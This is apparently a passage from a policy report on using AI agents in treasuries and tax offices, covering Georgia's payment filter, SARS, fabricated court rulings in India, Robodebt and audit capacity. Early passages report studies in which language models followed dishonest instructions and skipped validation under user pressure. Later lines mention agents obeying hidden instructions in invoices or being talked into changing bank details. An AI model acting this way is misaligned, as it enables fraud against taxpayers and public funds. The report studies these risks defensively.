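The researchers then had people write instructions for language models and for human assistants. The models, which are now several generations old, carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than the humans did. Warnings added to the models' instructions reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. A ban on the specific form of cheating worked better than a general reminder about ethics.

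Dice games involve small sums and no risk of prison, so the percentages do not predict how officials would behave. The difference between human and machine assistants is more relevant, because Cashgate's organisers had to recruit accomplices, any of whom could refuse or later testify. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues found a related weakness when they had an impatient simulated user push the models to cut corners. The models often resisted when the user openly disagreed with them, but gave in every time the user pressed them to skip validation.

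If a minister instructs an agent to pay a friend's company, the instruction stays in the agent's log, where investigators can find it, provided that the minister's staff cannot edit the log. The same instruction given to a clerk by telephone leaves no record.

### Other languages and poor documents

The accounting tests use tidy files in English, but many treasuries receive letters in Portuguese, Swahili, Bengali or Khmer, and phone photos of delivery notes filled in by hand.

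Language models have generally performed worse in African languages than in English. *AfroBench* (Ojo et al., 2025) tested models on 64 African languages and found large gaps on most tasks, with better results in languages that had more training text. *MAPS* (Hofman et al., 2025) translated existing agent tests into other languages and found that agents became both less capable and less secure. Newer models have probably narrowed these gaps, but neither study covered invoices or tax letters, so the size of the gap on those documents is unknown. A tax office that writes to taxpayers in several languages should test each one separately, because otherwise speakers of the smallest language would get the most wrong answers and have the hardest time contesting them.

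An agent can misread handwriting before it begins any reasoning. A model that reads each handwritten digit correctly 99.5 per cent of the time would misread about 6 per cent of twelve-digit account numbers. The bank would reject some of the wrong numbers, and a comparison with the vendor master file would catch most of the rest. There is no such register for amounts, but many vouchers give the sum in both figures and words, and an agent could return any voucher on which the two disagree.

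A clerk also struggles with a bad photograph, and a model may well read it better, but a clerk in the same building can ask the storekeeper what it says.

### Accomplices, missing records and local law

In the tests by Jin and colleagues, the person giving the agent its task was always honest, whereas in Cashgate that person could have been one of the thieves. None of these benchmarks includes a group of officials who coordinate their answers.

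Few tests include tasks with missing records, because such tasks are hard to mark. Benchek and colleagues verified that an accountant could solve each task from the files provided and that it had one defensible answer. In a ministry whose delivery notes have disappeared, the only defensible answer may be that nobody can tell what was delivered without visiting the clinic. An agent that always produces an answer would do well on the test but give unsupported answers in the ministry.

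Law is the other large omission. The imaginary companies all follow American accounting rules, and the tasks leave out tax, auditing and work in several currencies. None of the companies has to keep within legal spending limits set by a parliament for each budget line. Another benchmark on Mercor's list, τ³-Banking, comes closest to testing work with a finance ministry's circulars. Agents handle customers' requests by finding and applying the right rules among about 700 linked policy documents. The best result is 59.8 per cent, by Kimi K3.1 Pro. Mercor's test documents are complete, whereas a treasury's current circular may exist only on one official's desk.

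The tests also don't compare agents with the staff they would assist or replace, which would be the most useful comparison. A clerk with two hundred vouchers a day, no bank statements and a broken scanner may make more mistakes than an agent that errs on 4.9 per cent of payments. A treasury could find out by giving both the same old vouchers from files that auditors have already judged, such as those on the Cashgate payments. It would have to remove the names first, because the audit reports are public and may be in the model's training data.

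## AI already in use in treasuries and tax offices

After Georgia's State Treasury switched on an AI filter in March 2025, it compared the model's decisions with its own officers' decisions on the same payment orders and published the results. Georgia keeps better records than most low-capacity states because nearly every public body pays its bills through one electronic system. The same software would probably do worse in a weaker treasury.

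### How Georgia checks a payment

When a Georgian ministry buys refrigerators, it starts on the state's procurement platform, which sends the contract details to the treasury. According to the State Treasury of Georgia's *Automation of payment authorization and treasury controls* (2025), ministry staff then register the commitment and the treasury approves it. Once the invoice is confirmed on the tax authority's portal, its data move to the treasury. Ministry staff prepare a payment order, approve it internally and submit it.

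Fixed rules then sort the order by type of spending, regardless of its size. Since 2015 the system has paid salaries and utility bills automatically, through what officials call the green channel. Orders for refrigerators go through the red channel, where a treasury officer decides whether to pay. The AI filter marks unusual-looking red-channel orders for officers to concentrate on. It has read-only authority, and officers make the final decision.

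Georgia's treasury wanted help because its workload had outgrown its staff. It has 75 employees and no regional offices, and the number of payment orders rose from 2.6 million in 2012 to 9.6 million in 2024, according to PEMPAL (2025), a network of finance officials that visited Tbilisi that year.

Georgia also built 42 models to look for anomalies in the green channel, where no officer sees the payments. These are easily confused with the red-channel filter. The IMF (2024), which helped develop the models for both channels, reported that both sets were in a test environment. The red-channel filter went live the following March, but in mid-2025 the treasury's head, Davit Gamkrelidze, told visitors that AI did not yet cover the green channel. In April 2026 Pattanayak and colleagues still described the 42 models as part of a prototype, and no published account describes them screening live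 payments.

Payments in the green channel may be the ones a weak treasury most needs to check. Georgia's treasury confirms that the budget has enough money for a salary payment, but does not check the amount. Payroll is one of the largest items in most budgets, and a ministry could inflate it or keep a dead employee on it and still pass that test every month.

### What 95 per cent agreement means

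Gamkrelidze (2025), in *AI-Driven Transformation in Treasury Operations*, compared the decisions on red-channel orders between 15 March and 15 May 2025:

| | Model approved | Model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Officer approved | 95.2% | 3.9% |
| Officer refused | 0.8% | 0.1% |

The IMF's *Making Artificial Intelligence Real* (2025) reports that over 800,000 orders were reviewed in the first months and calls the results promising, since the model and the officers agreed more than 95 per cent of the time. But officers refused only 0.9 per cent of orders, so a program that approved every order would have agreed with them 99.1 per cent of the time.

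The refusals are a better test. If the percentages hold for all 800,000 orders, officers refused about 7,200, of which the model refused only 800 and approved the other 6,400. Because the published percentages are rounded, the model could have refused anywhere from about 6 to 17 per cent of the orders that officers refused. It also refused around 31,200 orders that officers approved.

The filter still did better than chance. Officers refused about 2.5 per cent of the orders that the filter refused, nearly three times their refusal rate across all orders. An officer with time for only a few checks would do better to start with the orders the filter refused than to pick at random. But if officers checked only those orders, they would miss roughly eight in nine of the orders they now refuse.

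The officers' decisions are not a perfect standard either. Even if all 75 employees did nothing but review payments, each would have to check about 170 orders a working day to get through 800,000 in three months, which leaves less than three minutes per order. Some of the 31,200 orders that only the model refused may have contained errors that a hurried officer missed. The treasury could check this by having a senior officer re-examine a few hundred of them without knowing what the model had decided.

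Early on, the model slowed payment processing and gave no prediction for some orders. It also often could not explain why an order looked risky, leaving officers to guess what to check. The treasury retrains the model periodically, so it may have improved since.

The model was also built mainly to find mistakes. The IMF described the risks as typing errors in amounts, payees and accounting codes. Visiting officials recommended that Georgia also use AI to identify fraud. A false invoice with a valid supplier, a plausible amount and the right code would look much like an honest one. Most payments at Tembisa Hospital would have looked that way too.

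Gamkrelidze's stated goal is to raise the share of payments going through the green channel to over 90 per cent, with officers checking only orders that are high-risk or flagged by the software. The AI would then have authority to approve payments, because an order it did not flag would be paid without anyone looking at it. Based on the 2025 figures, giving it that authority would be a mistake.

### Pilots, plans and systems in use

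Most other treasuries have done less. PEMPAL found in 2025 that most of its members, in Europe and Central Asia, used no AI in treasury work. Announcements can make adoption look more advanced than it is, so the table separates what governments use from what they are testing or considering.

| Government | Use | Latest known status | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Flagging unusual payment orders | In use since March 2025 | Read |
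| Georgia | 42 models for automatic payments | Prototype, April 2026 | None yet |
| Georgia | Cash forecasting | Under study, February 2026 | None yet |
| Indonesia | Cash forecasting, anomaly detection | Presented as in use, 2025 | Read |
| Serbia | Checking signatures and stamps on payment documents | In use, 2025 | Read |
| Türkiye | Cash forecasting, payment processing | Pilot or testing, 2025 | None yet |
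| Rwanda | Classifying budget lines | Exploring, April 2026 | None yet |

Indonesia lists the most uses of AI among the Asian treasuries. Its officials told PEMPAL that they used machine learning to classify payment documents, look for fraud in village funds and detect anomalies on the government's payment platform. The result they reported was for a revenue forecast, which was off by 1.3 per cent on average. A forecast is easy to check because the true figure arrives a month later, while the true amount of fraud in a village fund stays unknown unless an auditor goes there. The Indonesian team could run only one forecasting model at a time because it lacked computing power.

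Georgia's cash forecasts show how long a pilot can take. Blanco (2025), in *International AI Experience in Government and Treasury*, reported that the World Bank and the treasury were testing many methods, and that daily figures were so erratic that weekly totals worked better. Four months later, Gvaladze (2026), in *Leveraging IT and Data Supporting Cash Management & Forecasting*, still listed Excel as the treasury's forecasting software. Staff had to clean the data every day, and spending units sent their information at different times, a problem that a better model would not solve.

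Rwanda's finance ministry is exploring whether machine learning can classify budget lines more accurately, according to Pattanayak and colleagues. They cite Brazil, where software assigned spending to functional categories in 8 hours, a job that used to take 1,000. Rwanda would also need to know how many lines the software put in the wrong category. A misclassified line can make a health programme look underfunded or overspent, but it does not send money to the wrong person. Classification is a sensible place to start using AI because the work is easy to check and reverse.

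ITWeb Africa's *Kenya turns to AI to handle its finances* reports that the principal secretary of Kenya's treasury has spoken of AI's potential to detect anomalies in spending, but described no system in operation. Yusuf's *Protecting Public Money in a World of Smart Systems with Artificial Intelligence* summarises research that ODI Global presented in Kigali, which found that AI in public finance was mostly experimental and extended existing analysis. It also raised the question of whether a ministry should spend scarce money on AI pilots or on staff who can challenge a vendor's promises.

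### South Africa's tax office

Tax offices have gone further than treasuries. The South African Revenue Service (SARS), one of the strongest tax administrations in Africa, uses software to issue assessments. The software calculates what a person owes from information held by employers, banks and other institutions, and the assessment stands unless the taxpayer files a correction. SARS had issued more than 6.9 million of these assessments by 30 September 2026, a fifth more than a year earlier, and had extended them to some people with income beyond a salary, according to ITWeb's *SARS's expanded auto assessments pay off* (2026).

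For a salaried worker with one employer, an automatic assessment is probably more accurate than a form filled in by hand. But a taxpayer who trusts the assessment may not notice a missing deduction. An error in 1 per cent of cases would affect 69,000 people. The South African Revenue Service presents automatic assessments together with its investment in AI, so it is unclear how much of the calculation uses a trained model and how much uses fixed rules. That distinction matters less to the taxpayer than whether the employer's data were right.

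SARS also compares data from several sources to find people whose declared income does not match their economic activity (Moonstone, *Connected data is strengthening the fight against tax evasion*). Senegal's risk score did the same with far fewer records. SARS says humans make the final compliance decisions (Bettencourt, *Sars unleashes AI on tax cheats*).

Ask Lwazi, the digital assistant of the South African Revenue Service (SARS), answers more than 3 million queries a year that officials used to handle. *SARS backs Ramaphosa 90-day AI plan and points to Ask Lwazi* (Williams, 2026) describes it as "evolving towards agentic capability". SARS is also extending automation in assessments, compliance, customs and debt collection, according to *SARS uses AI to handle 3m taxpayer interactions annually* (Malinga, 2026). Its commissioner, Johnstone Makhubu, calls AI "a cornerstone of our transformation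 strategy" (SAnews, *SARS backs government drive to deploy AI for improved public services*, 2026). These are plans, and SARS has not yet shown an assistant that acts on a taxpayer's account.

If the South African Revenue Service (SARS) builds an assistant that can change taxpayers' details, bank details will be the weak point. An investigation by South Africa's Tax Ombud found that fraudsters had taken over taxpayers' online profiles, changed their bank details and redirected their refunds. Moonstone's *Tax filing season will put new security measures to the test* reports that some victims waited years for SARS to resolve their cases. A thief who could persuade an assistant to change an account number would not need the taxpayer's password. Checking only the claim would also miss the theft, because the refund is genuine but goes to the wrong account.

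### Why savings figures show little

In June 2026 Makhubu said that AI had helped to stop more than R100 million in improper payments, a claim first reported in Whitehead's *SARS Says AI Has Blocked Over R100-Million in Improper Outflows* (2026). SARS paid R40 billion in refunds during the previous filing season, according to allAfrica's *SARS Says R40 Billion Went Back to South Africans Last Year* (2026). Even if AI had helped to stop the whole R100 million in that season, that amount would equal 0.25 per cent of the refunds.

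The figure could represent a success or a failure, depending on numbers that were not reported with it. Suppose the older rules would have stopped R70 million of the R100 million anyway, and another R20 million turned out to be genuine refunds that SARS later released. The new software would then have saved R10 million, less its cost. If R2 billion in false claims still got through, the software would have caught only a small share of the fraud. However, it may also deter fraudsters who expect to be caught, and a count of blocked payments leaves out that benefit.

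SiliconNigeria's *Adopting AI Responsibly in Public Finance* (2025) reported that South Africa had added $18 billion to its yearly revenue since introducing tools such as chatbots and facial recognition. That increase can mislead because revenue also rises with prices, wages and the number of taxpayers. If a tax office collects R1.5 trillion a year and its revenue grows 6 per cent annually, it will collect about R287 billion more per year after three years, roughly $16 billion at 18 rand to the dollar, even without new software.

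Rich governments publish figures like these too. The United States Treasury credited AI tools with preventing $1 billion of fraud in 2024. According to Gizmodo, government auditors estimate that fraud costs federal agencies between $233 billion and $521 billion a year, so the saving was at most 0.4 per cent of the loss.

A tax office can cheaply produce better evidence by leaving a random tenth of claims under the old rules for one season, then auditing some claims from both groups, including unflagged ones. Such evidence is rare. The World Bank (2025) notes that tax administrations often start without shared models or published performance reports. Its own prototype for selecting audits was trained on invented data, then tested on anonymised records from Georgia's tax office. The Bank calls the prototype's accuracy rate promising. But as the treasury's figures show, accuracy can be high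 when most cases are honest, even if the model misses most of the dishonest ones.

### Three judgments that did not exist

In 2019, before AI drafting tools became common, India introduced a faceless assessment scheme for taxes. Software assigns each case to a unit of officials who may be anywhere in the country. The taxpayer never meets them, and all messages pass through a central office. This makes bribery harder, but it also prevents companies from pointing out a misunderstanding to an officer in person.

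In March 2025 India's National Faceless Assessment Centre assessed the income of the company KMG Wires at 279.1 million rupees, though the company had declared 30.9 million. The Bombay High Court quashed the assessment in October because the officer had relied on three court rulings that, the judges said, "do not exist at all" (Bar & Bench, *Bombay High Court pulls up tax officer*). The judges warned officials to check AI results before relying on them.

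Press reports describe the rulings as AI-generated, and they probably were, because language models are known for inventing plausible case names. But no one appears to have proved it. The reports name no tool and mention no record of its use or admission by the officer. According to Taxheal's *Delhi High Court Quashes Assessment Order Based on AI-Generated Precedents* (the title names the wrong court), the tax department conceded only that the references might have been an inadvertent error, which it had since corrected. The judges did not need to settle the question, because an assessment based on nonexistent rulings is invalid whether or not AI produced them.

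AI would explain only part of the failure. The officer treated purchases worth 21.5 million rupees as unverified on the ground that the supplier had not answered a notice, but *KMG Wires Pvt. Ltd. v. NFAC (Bombay High Court)* records that the supplier had replied with supporting documents. The court also found that the officer had added to the company's income without first showing the company the workings. An agent that read the whole file might have noticed the supplier's reply, and a search of a law database would have exposed the false rulings within seconds.

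The court sent the case back to the tax office for a fresh decision. If officials want to rely on earlier rulings, they must give KMG Wires at least seven days to respond to them, according to LiveLaw's *'Don't Blindly Trust AI'*. The company had lawyers and a large sum at stake, but a shopkeeper facing a demand for 20,000 rupees might well pay it, because a lawyer would cost more and an invented ruling looks real to anyone who does not check it.

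### Indonesia's Coretax, a failure without AI

Indonesia's tax office had a major system failure in 2025 that did not involve AI. On 1 January it launched Coretax, a national system for registration, invoices, payments and returns that cost about 1.3 trillion rupiah (some $80 million). Coretax replaced a collection of older programs almost at once. Many taxpayers could not log in or obtain the digital certificates needed to sign documents. Companies could not issue tax invoices, which some customers require before they pay.

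Tax revenue in January 2025 was about 89 trillion rupiah, 42 per cent lower than a year earlier. Coretax was only one cause. The finance ministry also pointed to lower commodity prices, changes to the tax withheld from wages and later deadlines for value-added tax. Revenue for the whole of 2025 was less than 1 per cent below the previous year's, so the government probably collected much of the January shortfall later in the year.

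The most effective fix came in February, when the tax office responded to pressure from parliament by letting companies use the old invoicing program alongside Coretax. It also waived penalties for filings and payments that were late because of the change. That autumn, a new finance minister brought in outside programmers to fix the remaining faults and publicly criticized the quality of the contractor's code. In 2026, taxpayers began filing their annual returns through Coretax.

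An AI agent working in the tax office that January would have seen records suggesting that hundreds of thousands of companies had stopped invoicing. With authority to send penalty notices, it could have fined them for a problem the tax office had caused. A fraud model trained on earlier years would have found signs of evasion nearly everywhere. Indonesian officials knew why the invoices were missing because companies were complaining to them and newspapers were covering the story. An agent needs a way to receive such information, and someone needs the power to suspend it on the day a new system goes live.

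### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Two rich states have already used software that led them to demand money from large numbers of innocent people. Neither system used a language model. Both states had better records, courts and auditors than the states discussed here, and it still took years to stop the harm.

Australia's welfare agency began the scheme known as Robodebt in 2015 and expanded it the next year. It compared the income people had reported every fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where the two disagreed and the person did not supply payslips, the software spread the annual figure evenly over the year. For example, a student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose the job and then claim benefits. The software averages the student's annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. The student then appears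 to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and receives a demand for repayment.

The software did the simple arithmetic correctly, but the government made the mistake of treating an average as evidence and no longer having officials check with employers. It unlawfully raised about A$1.76 billion in debts against some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

Members of an administrative tribunal ruled against the method as early as 2017, but the tribunal did not publish those decisions, and the agency neither appealed nor changed its practice. Journalists and a campaign by people who had received demands made the scheme notorious that year. The ombudsman investigated it and let it continue. When one woman took her case to the Federal Court, the agency cancelled her debt, so the court had nothing to decide. A second case, brought with the help of a public legal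 aid office, forced the government to concede in November 2019 that such a debt was unlawful. A royal commission published its findings in 2023.

The Dutch tax authority also pays childcare benefits, and for more than a decade it wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. From 2013 it used a model trained on past cases to choose which applications officials should examine. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score. Officials received no explanation of why the model had selected a file.

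Officials used the model to select parents for investigation, but the law and the way they applied it caused most of the harm. Parents who could not prove they had paid a small part of their childcare bill could lose the whole benefit, so someone who had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 might have to repay the full €10,000. Families lost homes and jobs. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

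The highest administrative court upheld the demands for years. A lawyer who represented many of the parents, journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL, and a few persistent members of parliament brought the scandal to light. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the treatment of the parents in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The data protection authority found that the tax office had processed nationality data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way.

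### Who would stop it elsewhere

Some of these protections exist in weaker states. India's high courts hear challenges to tax assessments, and one court stopped the KMG Wires demand about seven months after it was issued. In 2021 Kenya's High Court ruled the rollout of a national digital identity card unlawful because the government had not first assessed the risks to people's data. South Africa has a Tax Ombud who investigates complaints and publishes the results. In Malawi, journalists kept Cashgate in the news.

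Oversight and legal redress are much weaker in some states. Officials in The Gambia and Zambia leave many audit findings unanswered, and most of Malawi's Cashgate cases had not reached trial six years after the thefts. A Malawian family challenging an automated tax demand might wait years for a hearing, and few poor countries have a legal aid office that could bring a test case on a family's behalf.

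The closest parallel to Robodebt in a poorer place is Jharkhand, where the state wrongly deleted ration cards. Much of what is known about those deletions came from researchers who surveyed households. Few governments would welcome or pay for such a survey, but a tax office that automated its demands could do part of the job itself by telephoning a random sample of the people who paid without objecting. Complaints alone would not reveal the errors, because many people who paid would not have known that they could object.

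The first known tribunal ruling against Robodebt's method came in March 2017, but the Australian government took more than two and a half years to concede that the method was unlawful. A government could shorten such a delay by limiting how many payment demands software may issue before an independent official has checked a sample, and by suspending collection on every similar case when a tribunal rejects one.

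Repaying people afterwards also depends on records. Australia could refund hundreds of thousands of people because it knew who had paid, how much and when. A tax office that cannot match assessments to collections, as was the case in The Gambia, would have trouble finding the people it owed.

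## Surveys, audits and official advice on readiness and oversight

The victims of Robodebt depended on tribunals, journalists and a legal aid office. A government that uses an AI agent for payments or tax needs people closer to the work who can tell when the agent is wrong. Most published evidence on whether such people exist is indirect. Surveys record which systems and laws a government has, while a few audits and interviews examine how officials supervise AI in practice.

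### Systems on paper

The broadest survey is the World Bank's GovTech Maturity Index. It scores governments on core systems such as the IFMIS, on online services and contact with citizens, and on the laws, skills and institutions behind them. The 2022 edition sorted 198 economies into four groups, with 69 in the top group and 30 in the bottom. Scores generally rise with income, and the bottom group is mostly poor or conflict-affected states.

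Tanzania reached the top group despite its low income and the weak commitment controls in its financial software. The index can overlook such weaknesses because it is based mainly on questions about whether a government has a system or an institution, and governments answer many of them.

PEFA assessments grade how much spending the external auditor covers, whether reports arrive on time, whether the government acts on them and how independent the auditor is. They do not test whether the auditors can examine software, so a country could get an A for external audit even if nobody there could check an AI agent that makes payments.

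### Who audits the agent

Australia's national auditor found in 2025 that the Australian Taxation Office's arrangements for governing its AI models were only partly effective, even though the office has far more staff and money than any tax office in a low-capacity state. The office had yet to carry out key parts of its 2022 strategy, on responsibilities, risk management and data ethics, according to *Getting to grips with AI*, an ODI Global report (Long, Botton and Nandakumar, 2025). The auditor also noted that more technical audits of AI tools would require investment in knowledge and skills. Audit offices in rich countries are generally only beginning to adapt their methods, according to the OECD's *AI in public financial management*.

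Audit offices in poorer countries have less capacity to begin with. External audits in The Gambia left much of the spending unexamined, and Malawi's auditor general had not reported the missing bank reconciliations. Offices that cannot fully audit existing spending are unlikely to have staff to spare for testing language models.

Auditors also need to be free to publish what they find. In November 2021 Sierra Leone's president suspended the auditor general, Lara Taylor-Pearce, shortly before her office was due to release its annual report, and parliament later removed her. In 2020 Ghana's president ordered the auditor general, Daniel Domelevo, to go on leave. The Supreme Court ruled the order unconstitutional in 2023, after he had retired. The Philippine constitution gives auditors more protection by setting seven-year terms for members of the Commission on Audit and guaranteeing the release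 of its budget. The commission has reported on flood walls that members of Congress allegedly profited from.

An auditor can test an agent without understanding how it works internally. The audit office could put a hundred false vouchers into the treasury's queue over a few months, with the central bank ready to block any that got through, and count how many the agent and the officers stopped. This requires people who know how fraud works, and audit offices already have some of them. It also requires permission, which a treasury might refuse to an auditor whom the president can dismiss at will.

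### Approval once, then silence

Few researchers have asked officials how they would supervise an agent. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from six federal, state and municipal agencies for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*. The officials described specialist units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, some of which could veto a project. Project teams consulted these units when they started work, used a new kind of data or moved to a new stage. The agencies generally did not treat oversight as a continuing job after approval.

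That arrangement suits software that behaves consistently. An agent's behaviour can change when its vendor updates the model or when suppliers learn which wording gets an invoice approved, and it can become outdated if the agent never receives a new circular. The German researchers therefore conclude that the departments using an agent must do much of the supervision, with some central oversight.

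The officials also said this would be difficult because few employees outside the digital units had the necessary skills, and heavy workloads made new duties feel like a burden. Relations with the compliance units were also often adversarial, and some project teams cut back their plans before showing them to those units. Teams that included compliance staff from the start reported better results.

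Six interviews are too few to show how government works in Germany, let alone in Malawi. The researchers recruited all six officials through a course on AI, so the officials were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Even so, if understaffing and one-off approvals are problems in Germany, there is little reason to expect a treasury with fewer trained people to avoid them.

### Reviewing 4,880 flags

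Suppose a treasury makes 200,000 payments a year, of which 0.5 per cent, or 1,000, are fraudulent. A detector catches 90 per cent of the fraud and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the honest payments. It flags 900 fraudulent payments and 3,980 honest ones, so only about 18 per cent of the 4,880 flagged payments are fraudulent.

A proper review might take an hour, as the officer opens the file, checks the supplier and calls the clinic. An officer who works seven hours a day for 220 days has 1,540 hours a year.

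| Method | Time per payment | Officers needed | Fraudulent payments reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every payment properly | 1 hour | 130 | 1,000 |
| Glance at every payment | 3 minutes | 6.5 | 1,000 |
| Review the flagged payments properly | 1 hour | 3.2 | 900 |
| The same, if the detector flags 5 per cent of honest payments | 1 hour | 7 | 900 |

The best argument for using the detector is that it makes proper review feasible. Three officers can do in a year what would otherwise take 130, although they won't see the 100 frauds the detector misses. Glancing at every payment would take six officers and would probably overlook most fraud with convincing paperwork. But the saving shrinks quickly as false flags increase, and few treasuries know their detector's false-flag rate before they start using it.

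A treasury can also review its largest payments without using a detector. In many countries a few large transactions make up most spending, so 13 officers could cover most of the money by properly reviewing the largest 20,000 payments. This would have caught many of the Cashgate cheques but few of Tembisa's split orders.

Ranking flagged cases by risk helps when officers cannot review them all. Brazil's customs authority uses a machine-learning system called SISAM to rank every import declaration by risk. The authority says that the riskiest 1 per cent of declarations contained 22 per cent of the classification errors and the riskiest 20 per cent contained 81 per cent. If 200,000 payments containing 1,000 frauds followed the same pattern, officers would find 220 frauds in the first 2,000 reviews, about one in nine, and 590 in the next 38,000, about one in 64.

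The arithmetic assumes that officers judge each file on its merits, but automation bias works against this. People may accept a machine's wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored a simulated flight with or without an automated aid. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it.

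In a treasury, an error like this would affect the 100 frauds that the detector misses. An officer who used to query odd vouchers may stop doing so once the software labels them "no flag". Conversely, because four out of every five flagged payments are honest, a tired officer may start clearing flags without opening the file. If the three officers wrongly clear a third of the frauds they see, the treasury stops 600 frauds instead of 900, and its records still show that a human reviewed every flag.

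Random checks would not easily expose the missed fraud. Of the 195,120 payments that the detector did not flag, 100 are fraudulent, so a random sample of 1,000 would include at least one of them only about 40 per cent of the time. Auditors can learn more by planting false vouchers, because they know how many there are.

### A detection rate without a source

Official advice sometimes quotes much better figures. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence as Public Financial Management Infrastructure*, a November 2025 blog post, says that national audit offices using anomaly detection report detection rates "exceeding 95% for high-risk transactions", compared with 40–60 per cent under traditional sampling.

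The figures cannot be traced to their source. The post attributes them to a 2024 World Bank and PEFA global report, but it links only to PEFA's home page and names no audit office, country or data set. PEFA grades how governments manage money and does not test fraud detectors, so it would be an unusual source for such a result.

The figures would be hard to use even with a source. Calculating a 95 per cent detection rate requires knowing the total, and nobody knows the total amount of fraud in a real treasury. "High-risk" may also mean only that the tool gave the transaction a high score, in which case a high detection rate is guaranteed. The post also gives no false-flag rate. A detector that caught 95 per cent of the fraud in the example and flagged 10 per cent of honest payments would produce 20,850 flags, enough to occupy more than 13 officers. A finance ministry should not base a purchase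 or a staffing plan on these numbers.

### Requests written by other people's agents

People who deal with a government can use AI too, and their requests add to the work of checking. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions in which officials or a reputable outside source blamed AI for a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a service. In 87 per cent of the cases, people used language models to write text and submitted it themselves. Some German social courts attributed much of a 55 per cent rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages.

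The researchers expect the greatest near-term risk where a successful request is worth money and complicated paperwork has so far limited the number of requests. Tax returns and court claims fit that description. One of their more serious cases concerns objections to property valuations in the Netherlands, so a city that automates its property tax, as Dakar has tried to do, might face a similar problem.

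Their evidence cannot show how much of each surge AI caused, and some surges began before ChatGPT came out. They searched 12 countries, none in Africa, and only Brazil was outside the high-income group. Fewer people in poor countries can pay for the best models, but generating text is now free or nearly free.

Longer documents would also slow the review of flagged payments. If a treasury queries an invoice and the supplier's chatbot generates a forty-page reply, a review might take two hours instead of one, and the treasury would need six officers instead of three. The treasury could limit the extra work by asking for specific documents on a standard form.

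The quickest defence is to make requests harder, through fees, limits or visits in person. Governments in the study did this in 17 per cent of cases, and it usually deters the poor first. In a tax office that sends automated demands, these barriers would also suppress useful complaints. A shopkeeper with a chatbot might discover that a ruling cited in a tax demand does not exist, which the company KMG Wires needed lawyers and a high court to establish. A surge of objections may mean that the agent sending the demands is wrong, so the tax office should examine a sample of the objections before charging for them.

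### Basic systems first, or AI now?

Advisers disagree about whether a government should repair its financial records and systems before it adds AI. Long and colleagues at ODI Global argue that AI depends on a certain level of digital maturity. They rely partly on the IMF's 2023 guidelines on digital finance systems, which class AI as an advanced function and warn that "the lack of foundational elements may undermine the possibility of such adoption". The ODI researchers also point to the shortage of fraud data for training models and the risk of depending on one supplier. Governments would need extra skilled staff to oversee AI, and the cost of those staff could offset the savings.

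Their evidence is mostly that low-income countries appear less often among the examples they collected, but a lack of money could explain that just as well as a lack of good records. They also acknowledge that there is little evidence on the costs and benefits of AI in public finance, which makes it hard to show that waiting is worthwhile.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Where Do I Start?* (2026) instead recommends a "dual-track approach" in which governments use AI and data tools on their existing records while long-term reform continues. The institute is right that such reform is slow, as the World Bank's IFMIS projects showed.

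Its examples are less convincing. Nigeria reportedly saved 13 billion naira a month by removing 50,000 ghost workers in 2016. That is 260,000 naira per worker, more than fourteen times the minimum wage then, so either the ghost workers were listed in senior posts or the figure is wrong. This saving and a similar one in Ghana came mostly from matching payrolls to verified identities, which does not require AI. The institute also credits India with cancelling 58.7 million false ration cards "while protecting real households", but Jharkhand's deletions showed that many cards a state calls false can belong to genuine households. Brazil's SISAM is the best example of AI in the paper, but it reads declarations that importers already file electronically.

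Advisers on both sides have interests of their own. The Gates Foundation, which funded the ODI report, also pays for digital payment and identity systems in poor countries. The IMF is financed mainly by its member governments and provides technical help with the basic systems that its guidelines put first. The Tony Blair Institute advises governments in more than 45 countries. Its largest donor in recent years has been the foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle, which sells databases and cloud services to governments. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but a ministry should ask each adviser for independently checked results.

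The two sides agree more on particular uses than on the general question. Both accept tools that flag odd invoices, rank tax cases or summarise documents for an official who decides. Neither recommends letting an agent pay suppliers by itself. An IMF blog post from June 2026 takes a middle position, advising governments to improve their data and run pilots at the same time.

The institute's list includes using AI to send low-risk cases down a faster route. If that route has no human check, the software has the authority to approve cases, as it would under the Georgian treasury's plans. Which reforms must come first therefore depends on how much authority the AI has. A treasury with imperfect data can start matching payrolls against death records, provided an official visits people before stopping their pay. It needs complete records and tested controls before it lets software release money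 based on a score.

### Fixed rules around the agent

*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an IMF note (Davidovic and Tourpe 2026), proposes a way to use agents in payments without letting them approve or carry out transfers. Payment systems follow fixed rules and their transfers may be irreversible, while a language model can give different answers to the same question. The note therefore divides a payment into three layers. In the first, an agent may interpret a request, search, compare and propose a payment. In the second, fixed rules decide whether the payment may go ahead, using a signed mandate that states who the agent acts for, how much it may spend and on what conditions. In the third, the payment system carries out the instruction without altering it.

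An agent could read the invoice for the health ministry's refrigerators, find the purchase order and draft the payment. Ordinary software would then check that the supplier is on the register, the amount does not exceed the order, the budget line has money left and two named officers have approved. The central bank would pay only if every check passed. The checks would stop the payment if the agent invented a supplier number or obeyed a hidden instruction in the invoice.

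Davidovic and Tourpe wrote about payments in general, mostly commercial ones. A shopper's bank enforces the limits on the shopper's agent and can lose money if it fails to do so. In a treasury, the same organisation may write the rules, run the agent and want the payment made. Davidovic and Tourpe acknowledge that people still set the thresholds and lists that the rules enforce, and Malawi's controls failed at that point. Anyone with the administrator rights handed out in Malawi could have raised an agent's limit from 5 million to 500 million kwacha, added a shell company to the supplier register and put the limit back the next day. The false payment would have passed every test and looked better controlled than the old cheques did.

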